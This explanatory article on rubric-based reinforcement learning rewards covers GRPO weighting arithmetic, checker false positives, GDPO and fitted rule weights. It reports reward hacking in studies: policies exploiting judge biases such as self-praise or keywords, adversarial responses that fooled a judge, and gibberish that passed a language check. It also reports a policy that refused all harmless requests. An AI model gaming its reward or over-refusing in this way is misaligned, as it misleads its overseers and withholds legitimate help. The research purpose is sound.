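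To test these precautions, the Huawei team collected 1,000 ordinary responses and made 1,000 defective ones. Some of the defective responses discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some gave a plausible wrong answer, and some used tricks that had fooled the checker in earlier searches. The table shows the percentage of ordinary responses the checker judged correctly (accuracy) and the percentage of defective ones it wrongly credited (false-positive rate).

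| Set-up | Accuracy, ordinary | False positives, no final answer | False positives, plausible but wrong | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Correct answers visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program, judge only | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

A fourth group, of irrelevant responses, rarely fooled any of the set-ups. On ordinary responses, accuracy barely changes, and the version without programs actually scores highest. A developer who tested the checkers only on ordinary responses would have no reason to choose the one that is harder to fool. (The correct scores came from a vote among other language models, so errors that those models share don't show up.)

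One adversarial response addressed a question about which book in a table was cheapest. It listed the prices, including $10 for the book about Asia, then added contour integrals and claimed that the algebra identified the book, without naming it. The judge gave it full credit, but the program gave it none because the extractor found no answer to copy.

Extraction is also vulnerable to such tricks. On adversarial responses, the standard system wrongly credited 21.4 per cent of the criteria that went through the extractor and 13.7 per cent of those that went to the judge. The two sets of criteria differ, so this doesn't show that judges are safer. But even a program that compares values correctly can give the wrong result if the extractor outputs a value that the response never stated.

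The team then trained a model on three datasets using RLR³ and compared the results with those of ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and better checking may not explain all of them, because RLR³ also rewards intermediate steps, rescales scores within each group and withholds the reward when a response fails essential criteria. For both methods, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

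### Why a checking error becomes an incentive

When a developer scores a fixed set of responses, a checking error makes the result less accurate but doesn't change the responses. In training, the scores determine what the policy writes next, so an error that consistently favours some feature makes that feature more common.

Suppose the policy writes four notices that all deserve a score of 0.8. One ends with "This notice contains all the information you need", and the judge mistakenly gives it 0.9. Under GRPO, that notice gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the mistake were only 0.01, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The next batch will probably contain slightly more notices with that sentence, and the judge will overrate those too.

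Random errors do less harm. If the judge overrates a different notice each time, at random, the updates mostly cancel out. Viswanathan and colleagues found some support for this when they reduced the number of judge scores per item from 25 to as few as three, which makes the average noisier. Results on IFEval and InFoBench hardly changed, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. But averaging can't remove a preference that appears in all 25 scores.

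In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors by adding known ones to a judge. In their set-up, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it detects a single irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the first judge's score separately.

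The experiments tested four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, a fixed structure, and self-praise in the response. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained with each feature on two datasets, VerIF's training instructions and HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, defined as the point where the two scores had separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. It also gives the policy's final score on a related test, which was IFBench for the instruction-following runs.

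| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerIF instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerIF instructions | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerIF instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

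Training without any bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every hacked policy scored lower than the policy trained this way, and four of the six scored below the untrained model.

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, the policy discovered features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task also reinforces a feature that often accompanies good work, so the policy produces it more and collects the bonus more often. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it also held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. In the two runs without hacking, the bonus rewarded a warm closing on VerIF's instructions and a fixed structure on HealthBench. Those features may have been too rare for the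 policy to discover in the time it had.

A benchmark judged by a language model can miss this damage. The policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard after training on VerIF's instructions with the self-praise bonus, and 8.5 after training without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits.

They also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs, without access to the clean scores. It compared early responses with late ones and, in all six runs, placed the onset within six steps of the range the researchers had calculated. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six.

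CHERRL makes the problem easier to see than in ordinary training. It adds a large bonus for one feature at a time, whereas a real judge may have many weaker biases. The "clean" judge is also a language model, so it probably has biases of its own.

### Exact about one property, blind to the rest

Flattery and advanced mathematics don't affect a program's verdict, but its test may not quite match what the user wanted. Because the program always gives the same verdict on the same text, any mismatch produces a consistent error, which training can exploit. In CHERRL, the bonus for particular words could have come from a program that searched for those words with perfect accuracy, and the policy would have had the same incentive to repeat them.

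Viswanathan and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch. A user asked for a translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one checklist item was whether the text was in Spanish. On that item, a response made of fragments from several languages got 100 from the program and 0 from the judge, for an average of 50. It got 0 for translation accuracy, so its total was 25. A good translation scored above 95, so it would still have been the preferred response in DPO. But in a GRPO group where every other response got 0, the gibberish would have had the highest reward.

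Their ablations gave mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using both programs and the judge gave the best overall FollowBench score, 75.3, compared with 73.6 for programs alone and 73.8 for the judge alone. But on format constraints, where programs should be strongest, the judge alone scored 68.7 and programs alone 62.7. When they started from the base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, removing the programs raised the Arena-Hard score from 19.4 to 23.1 and the FollowBench score from 51.7 to 55.3.

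Using both a program and a judge on the same item also has a drawback. If the judge miscounts a 119-word notice as over the limit, averaging the two scores can cut a correct 100 to 50. VerIF avoids this by checking hard constraints with code alone. But the code will then accept three bullet points that each contain only "Thanks", and the notice loses reward for them only if a soft constraint covers their content.

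## What a weight does in a training step

A weight sets how much a criterion's score adds to the reward. The weight alone doesn't determine how strongly the criterion changes the policy, because GRPO uses the gap between each response's reward and the group's mean. If all the responses in a group score the same on a criterion, it has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

A criterion's effective weight is the influence it actually has. It depends on the criterion's nominal weight, how much its scores vary within the group, and whether they rise and fall with the scores on other criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish how much a criterion should count, which its points express, from how well its verdict separates the responses the policy is currently writing.

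### From weight to pull

Write s_ik for the score of response i on criterion k, and σ_R for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward is a plain weighted sum, the advantage splits into one term for each criterion:

A_i = Σ w_k (s_ik − mean(s_k)) / σ_R

The term for criterion k has a typical size of w_k σ_k / σ_R, where σ_k is the standard deviation of that criterion's scores within the group. Since σ_R is the same for every criterion, we can compare criteria by the product w_k σ_k alone, which we call the criterion's pull.

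Suppose the policy writes eight notices for the landlord, and the rubric has two criteria, the word limit with a weight of 1 and helpfulness with a weight of 3. Four notices meet the limit, so the word-limit scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge gives four notices 0.75 for helpfulness and the other four 0.65, so the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight gives a pull of 0.5 for the word limit and 0.15 for helpfulness. The word limit therefore has more than three times the pull of helpfulness, with a third of the weight.

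If the higher helpfulness scores fall equally on short and long notices, the two criteria are uncorrelated and the group looks like this.

| Notices | Word limit | Helpfulness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short, more helpful | 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 | +1.25 |
| Two short, less helpful | 1 | 0.65 | 2.95 | +0.67 |
| Two long, more helpful | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −0.67 |
| Two long, less helpful | 0 | 0.65 | 1.95 | −1.25 |

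The update makes the short, less helpful notices more likely and the long, more helpful ones less likely. When criteria are uncorrelated, the variance of the reward is the sum of the squared pulls, here 0.25 + 0.0225 = 0.2725. The word limit accounts for about 92 per cent of this variance and helpfulness for 8 per cent, even though helpfulness has three quarters of the total weight. Helpfulness would need a weight of 10 to match the word limit's pull.

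Multiplying both weights by 10 wouldn't help, because σ_R would also grow tenfold and the advantages would stay the same. Weights of 1 and 3, 10 and 30, or 0.25 and 0.75 all produce the same update. Only the ratio between the weights matters, and its effect depends on the spread of the scores. A judge that used more of the scale, giving 0.4 and 1 instead of 0.65 and 0.75, would raise the pull of helpfulness from 0.15 to 0.9. Rewording the judge's instructions could therefore change a criterion's influence more than doubling its weight would.

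In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found that a reward with a large spread can dominate training. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. For the Japanese model Sarashina, readability consistently varied more than accuracy during training. GRPO raised its readability from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A Llama model trained in the same way sometimes stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

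### When every response meets the limit

For a pass-or-fail criterion, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that pass. It is largest when half pass. The table tracks the word limit as the policy learns to meet it, assuming the pull of helpfulness stays at 0.15 and the two criteria stay uncorrelated.

| Notices within the limit | Standard deviation | Limit's share of the variance |
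|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.43 | 89% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0% |

The word limit keeps most of its influence until no notice violates it. Once all eight notices meet the limit, helpfulness determines the whole update. Each reward is then only 0.15 away from the mean, but GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation, which is also 0.15, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Being more helpful now raises a notice's advantage by 2, up from about 0.6 before.

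This helps if the judge's scores reflect real differences, but GRPO enlarges the judge's errors just as much. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting variance of the estimated gradient, which, other things being equal, is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. When the word limit saturates in this example, the reward's variance falls from 0.2725 to 0.0225, which raises the lower bound about twelvefold.

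Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found an extreme case while training agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. It also earned a small reward, weighted by 0.1, for predicting its next observation more accurately. When every attempt in a group failed, they all got the same task reward, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged whatever small terms still varied.

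Lowering the coefficient to 0.03 and then to 0.01 made no real difference. The enlarged advantages stayed at a scale of 7 to 9, and every agent ended with a success rate of 1 per cent or less, although the typical agent predicted its observations almost perfectly. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

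This is a single-author preprint, and its training code normalises up to 200 steps together, which allows much larger advantages than eight notices could produce. But the cancellation follows from algebra whenever the small term supplies nearly all of the variation. It fails when another varying term, such as Wang's penalty for invalid actions, is of similar size.

Saturation also doesn't help a harder criterion that almost every response fails, because that criterion's scores barely vary either. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mathematics training with equal weights, format and length rewards approached their maximum while accuracy fell, leaving few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

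### Criteria that rise and fall together

The squared pulls add up to the reward's variance only when the criteria are uncorrelated. In general, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out, the variance that GRPO divides by is the sum of all the covariances between the weighted scores, including each score's covariance with itself:

Var(R) = Σ_k Σ_l w_k w_l Cov(s_k, s_l)

Suppose the rubric gains a third criterion, "can be read in under a minute", also with a weight of 1, and the same four notices pass it. The two length criteria now contribute four covariances of 0.25 each, or 1 in total. They account for 98 per cent of the variance, and the update is the same as if the word limit had a weight of 2. The two overlapping criteria on vivid language in the OpenRubrics example probably had a similar effect.

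A correlation can also work against a criterion. Ichihara and colleagues derive how closely a single reward tracks the advantage. With the weights written out, their result is

Corr(s_k, A) = Σ_l w_l Cov(s_k, s_l) / (σ_k σ_R)

For uncorrelated criteria, this is the pull divided by σ_R, which gives 0.96 for the word limit and 0.29 for helpfulness in the original group. If extra words make a notice more helpful, so that the four long notices all score 0.75 for helpfulness and the four short ones all score 0.65, the short notices get a reward of 2.95 and the long ones 2.25. The correlation between helpfulness and the advantage is then −1, so every update makes the less helpful notices more likely, even though helpfulness has three times the weight of the limit.

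All these quantities come from one group of responses, so a criterion's effective weight changes across prompts and training steps. A developer can calculate it from the scores the system already records, but not from the rubric alone.

### Reward gain

A standard deviation doesn't show whether the scores vary because the responses differ or because the judge is inconsistent. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, separate the two. They ask a judge whether a response meets a criterion and take the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the score, D_k. The reward gain of the criterion is the gap between the average scores of responses that really meet it and those that don't:

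Δ_k = E[D_k | criterion met] − E[D_k | criterion not met]

If meeting a criterion raises the judge's expected score on it by Δ_k, and the criterion has weight w_k, the expected reward rises by w_k Δ_k. This product is the criterion's effective coefficient. Two criteria with equal weights can have very different effective coefficients if the judge is much more decisive about one of them. When Mistral-7B judged responses in PointRubric, a dataset with correct labels for every criterion, the gains Δ_k averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

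The same idea applies to scores between 0 and 1. If the four notices that got 0.75 really are helpful and the other four aren't, helpfulness has a reward gain of 0.1, while the program that counts words has a gain of 1. Multiplying these gains by the weights gives coefficients of 0.3 and 1. Real differences in whether responses meet a criterion contribute Δ_k √(p(1 − p)) to the standard deviation. With half of the notices helpful (p = 0.5), that is 0.05, the figure used above. Inconsistency in the judge would increase the standard deviation without increasing the gain.

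Fan and colleagues then ask when unequal gains put responses in the wrong order. They count a response as better if it meets more criteria. With K equally weighted criteria, the difference in reward between responses i and j splits exactly into three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

- B = (average gain) × (S_i − S_j) / K, where S_i is the number of criteria that response i meets. This is the difference that would remain if all the gains were equal and the judge made no other errors.
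- G = (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − average gain)(Y_ik − Y_jk), where Y_ik is 1 if response i meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. G is positive when the response that meets more criteria happens to meet those with high gains.
- E is the average difference in residuals, meaning how far each score lies from the judge's usual score for a response that meets, or fails, that criterion.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 1, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5. One notice meets the second and third criteria, and another meets only the first. B is 0.5/3, or 0.17, which favours the notice that meets two criteria. G is −0.33, which favours the other notice, so without residuals that notice wins by 0.17.

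In the PointRubric data, Mistral-7B's scores ordered 99.0 per cent of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.4 per cent when it was negative. As a possible remedy, Fan and colleagues equalised the gains, using the correct labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that responses that failed it averaged 0 and those that met it averaged 1. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and prompts with 16 criteria each, it fell from 36.99 to 21.95 per cent.

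Equalising removes G but enlarges E. If the helpfulness judge has a gain of 0.1 and typically errs by 0.02, dividing by the gain turns the error into 0.2. A low gain often indicates that the judge can't distinguish good responses from bad ones on that criterion, in which case its small influence is useful.

Matching the weights to each criterion's importance didn't reliably help either. PointRubric's official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues used them to define the correct ranking, then compared rewards that used the same weights with rewards that used equal ones. The official weights had no clear advantage, even though they defined the correct ranking. They improved the rewards' ranking in four of ten settings, made it worse in four and left it unchanged in two, and the differences were under two points.

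### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, dual-centre clipping, leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one criterion can contribute. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all responses and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster so that the scores are as close as possible to their cluster's median. It raises any score below the lower median to that median and reduces any score above the upper median to that one. The reward is the usual weighted average of the clipped scores.

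For example, two responses judged on three criteria might get scores of −6, −4, −3, 5, 6 and 20. The medians are −4 and 6, so the 20 becomes 6 and the −6 becomes −4. The criterion with the score of 20 can no longer outweigh the other two. With equal weights, no criterion can change the difference between two rewards by more than the distance between the medians divided by the number of criteria.

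Clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.30 to 77.22 per cent for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99 to 42.12 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B on the longer rubrics. Most of the benefit seems to come from the upper limit, since 1,004 of 1,964 groups were correctly ranked with that limit alone and 1,007 with both limits.

Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The table gives the average over three runs on WritingBench, where a separate model scores writing from 10 to 100.

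| Scores used in the reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 |
| Raw scores | 45.8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 48.5 |
| Clipped scores | 52.2 |

The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.42. The probability row is the fairer comparison for most developers, because typical rubric scores are bounded, unlike raw log-probability differences. Better ranking can't fully explain the gains, since probabilities ranked responses about as well as raw scores did with this judge and still trained a better policy. GRPO uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, and clipping changes both. The result comes from one small policy and one writing benchmark, so it is unclear how well the method works on rubrics that combine scores from a judge and a program.

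### Normalising each criterion before adding

Another approach is to remove differences in spread before the weights apply. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, do this in three steps:

1. For each criterion, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation on that criterion.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of criteria.

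In the group of eight notices, the first step turns both the word-limit scores and the helpfulness scores into +1 and −1, so the pulls equal the weights, 1 and 3.

| Notices | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short, more helpful | +1.25 | +4 |
| Two short, less helpful | +0.67 | −2 |
| Two long, more helpful | −0.67 | +2 |
| Two long, less helpful | −1.25 | −4 |

The long, more helpful notices now rank above the short, less helpful ones, as the rubric's author presumably wanted. Helpfulness accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

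The NVIDIA team's main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it leads on one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for leading on both as for leading on one.

GDPO was tested on tool calling, where a model has to call the right software function in the right format, and on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages.

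| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every row. The tool-calling results are averages of five runs, which makes them more convincing than most in this area. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, both methods made answers much shorter and lowered accuracy, but GDPO lowered it less. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is a little strong, because GRPO was slightly more accurate on the easier MATH test with the 7B model (94.1 against 93.9) and on AMC, another competition, with Qwen3-4B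 (85.2 against 84.3).

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, failed on tool calling. Accuracy was 29.3 per cent, and none of the responses had the correct format. This seems to conflict with Wang's result, where the same change rescued training. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When responses are equally correct, ordinary GRPO enlarges the differences in their format rewards, but without the division those differences stay small. Whether enlarging a small reward helps or harms training depends on whether that reward is worth having.

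Support from other groups is mixed. In *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains models on internal signals such as their own certainty, accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately and drifted down when the rewards were added first. When Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward in their translation task, Sarashina improved on both accuracy and readability. But when Hu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on code generation with seven rewards, the average pass rates differed by no more than 0.2 points for three of the four model sizes. GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest.

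Hu and colleagues were promoting their own method, CorrGRPO, which had the highest average at every size. It keeps GRPO's weighted sum but uses a divisor based on the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. In one of their examples, a single reward with a large spread accounts for 91 per cent of the total that GRPO uses to set the divisor, and CorrGRPO removes that dominance. However, it changes the size of the update, not the balance between criteria within a group. The word limit would still account for 92 per cent of the variance among the eight notices. Once all of them met the limit, though, the advantages would be only +0.15 and −0.15, so CorrGRPO wouldn't enlarge the judge's errors as GRPO does.

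GDPO, by contrast, always enlarges small differences, because it gives every criterion the same spread in every group. GRPO does so only when the other criteria barely vary. Under GDPO, if the helpfulness scores differ by 0.001 through chance alone, they still get a pull of 3. Fan and colleagues' experiment with equal gains suggests that this could be harmful when a judge is unreliable, although they rescaled by the gain instead of the standard deviation and tested rankings, not training. A nearly saturated criterion also keeps its full pull, so the word limit counts for as much when seven of the eight notices meet it as when four do.

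Overlapping criteria still count more than once. Ichihara and colleagues' second theorem covers rewards normalised in this way. For the rubric with two identical length criteria, if all three criteria have equal weights, the theorem gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for each length score and 0.45 for helpfulness.

The NVIDIA team report that training sometimes failed to converge without the third step. More importantly, giving criteria equal spread doesn't make them equally easy to satisfy. In the mathematics runs, both GRPO and GDPO reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped over the same period. Liu and colleagues found that a model often maximises a much easier reward first regardless of the weights, so even after normalisation a weight may not produce the priority the developer intended.

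## Setting the weights, and what experiments with them found

If a developer doesn't set any weights, every criterion counts equally. According to *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), several criteria about formatting or tone can then together outweigh the one about factual correctness, and overlapping criteria count the same quality more than once.

Developers can choose the weights by hand, have the model that writes the rubric choose them, fit them to examples of better and worse responses, or adjust them during training. Fan and colleagues also mention weights based on the correlations among criteria, which could reduce double counting.

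### Weights from labels

Gunjal and colleagues combined the first two methods. For each medical or scientific question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake). Essential criteria covered critical facts or safety checks, and a response that missed one was invalid. The researchers then chose a numerical weight for each label.

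| Label | Weight | Share of criteria | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 31% | 42% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34% | 33% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22% | 9% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13% | 16% |

The shares are for the medical training data, and the last column is calculated from the two before it. Weighting by label instead of equally raises the essential criteria's share from 31 to 42 per cent, a fairly modest shift.

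Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using the labels. In explicit aggregation, a judge (GPT-4o-mini) gives each criterion a yes or a no, and the reward is the usual weighted average. Implicit aggregation needs no numerical weights. The judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1.

Implicit aggregation had the best results overall. Its relative improvement over a judge that rated responses without a rubric was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over a judge that compared each response with a reference answer was small. Gunjal and colleagues say that explicit weights give more control but can be brittle and hard to tune.

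The comparison between the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the implicit judge is also given all the criteria together, uses a ten-point scale, and its score can reflect faults that the rubric doesn't list. However, nobody can calculate how much any one criterion affected that score.

### What happened without the labels

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts to see which parts of a rubric mattered. They used rubrics written by o3-mini and tested the model on 1,000 other prompts.

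| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, no labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% |

The policy scored 1.6 points higher without the labels, but this is weak evidence that labels do harm. The paper gives no error bars for these runs. A similarly described run elsewhere, with implicit aggregation and the full rubric, scored 35.9 per cent instead of 37.2, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

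The paper also doesn't specify which aggregation method the ablation used, and the result means different things under each. With explicit aggregation, removing the labels would presumably replace the weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 with equal ones. With implicit aggregation, it would only hide the labels from the judge, which could still give a correct diagnosis more weight than a friendly tone.

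The ablation shows that one 7-billion-parameter base model, trained on health questions, could do about as well without these labels as with them. It doesn't show that weights don't matter in general, because it tested only one fairly mild set. A stronger scheme might have a larger effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, triples the weight of critical criteria and gives formatting and duplicate criteria no weight. Training on essential criteria alone is also a form of weighting, with 0 for everything else, and it had the lowest score.

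Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls made no difference because language models are bad at anticipating mistakes. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a reason. The paper says that pitfalls describe what a good response avoids, so a response earns credit for meeting them. But one sample pitfall, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", describes a bad response. Its weight is +0.9, so a judge that took it literally would reward the omission.

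Weights tailored to each task don't seem to help much either. *RUBAS* compared weights that the judge generated for each task with a single hand-chosen set for all tasks. Across three models, the single set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher on usefulness. The researchers kept the single set because it was simpler and easier to reproduce.

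### Fitting weights to a ranking

A developer who can't say whether courtesy deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 may still know which of two notices is better. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this kind of knowledge to set weights at OpenAI, before rubrics became common in training. They had a reward model that measured only helpfulness. They wanted the policy to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without lecturing the user, while still answering harmless ones. Their total reward added a weighted sum of rule scores to the helpfulness score:

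R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i

Most of the φ_i are probabilities, estimated by a language model, that some statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The others combine these statements into five classes, from an ideal response to one with disallowed content. The fitting works like this:

1. For each prompt, a language model writes four responses of known quality. If the policy should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response that complies.
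2. The developer's written policy determines how the four should rank.
3. An optimiser finds the weights that minimise the average of max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)) over all pairs.
4. The researchers check the ranking on prompts that they kept out of the fitting.

The expression in step 3 is called a hinge loss. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a judgmental refusal 2.0 and an ideal one 1.5. With no rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the rules deduct 1.5 points for the judgmental tone, that refusal's total falls to 0.5, one point below the ideal refusal, and the loss is zero. Because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

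In human evaluations, the policy trained with fitted rules avoided unsafe content 97.3 per cent of the time and answered 97.0 per cent of harmless requests. A policy trained on human safety rankings avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 84.7 per cent of harmless requests.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand on a smaller model. They gave the ideal class a weight of 1, the disallowed class −1, and the other classes values in between. They then repeated the training with all the weights multiplied by 10.

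| Rule weights | Ideal refusal style | No unsafe content | No needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

(In the paper's appendix, the headings of the last two columns appear to be swapped, since they contradict its text and main results.)

Multiplying every weight in a rubric by 10 has no effect under GRPO, but it has a large effect here because the helpfulness score stays the same, so the rules count ten times as much relative to it. With the smaller weights, the rules were too weak to change how the model phrased its refusals.

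The fitted weights gave the best style and the fewest needless refusals, but also the most unsafe content of the three. On a score that combines the two kinds of error, they scored 94.1, against 93.1 and 92.9 for the hand-set weights, with standard errors between 0.8 and 0.9. The fitted version could also use each statement separately, while the hand-set version used only the five classes. So fitting seems mostly to have changed the balance between safety and usefulness, and its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to find the right scale by trial and error.

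Fitted weights also can't reflect a priority that is missing from the examples. When Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model on human safety rankings, the resulting policy refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the rankings had a refusal marked as a bad response. The safety data caused this problem even though it made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data.

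Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derive criteria from preferences and leave a judge to weigh the criteria. A language model proposes criteria that explain why people preferred one response to another, revises any that favour the wrong response, and keeps a small, varied set. With criteria from only 70 pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 per cent on RewardBench2, a test of reward models, compared with 78.2 per cent for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

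### What fixed weights can express

All of these methods end with a fixed set of weights, so it is worth asking which trade-offs a weighted sum can produce at all. Suppose there are three policies for writing the landlord's notices, with these average scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Concision |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 0 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The middling policy is undominated, because neither of the others is at least as good on both criteria, but no weights make it the best. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on concision, the long policy scores w, the short one scores 1 − w, and the middling one scores 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the other two policies always scores higher.

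Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights have a basic flaw. A weighted sum can reach the parts of the Pareto front (the set of all undominated trade-offs) that bulge outwards, but not the dents.

This is right if the only choices are the three policies above. But a language model picks its responses at random, so it can write a long notice half the time and a short one the other half. Its average scores are then 0.5 and 0.5, which beats the middling policy on both criteria. In general, a policy's average score on a criterion is

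E[s_k] = Σ_y π(y) s_k(y)

where π(y) is the probability of response y. Mixing two policies therefore gives an average anywhere on the straight line between them, which fills in the dents. Once policies can randomise freely, every trade-off that is still undominated is optimal for some set of weights (a few of which may be zero).

Lu and colleagues point out that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a complicated way. This can keep training from finding the best policy, but it doesn't mean that the weighted sum can't express the goal.

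In practice, a small change in the weights can also move the optimum a long way. In the example, the best policy switches from writing only short notices to writing only long ones when the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.49 to 0.51. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two earns the same reward. A developer who wants 70 per cent long notices can't get them by setting the weight to 0.7. The optimum moves more gradually if the front is curved.

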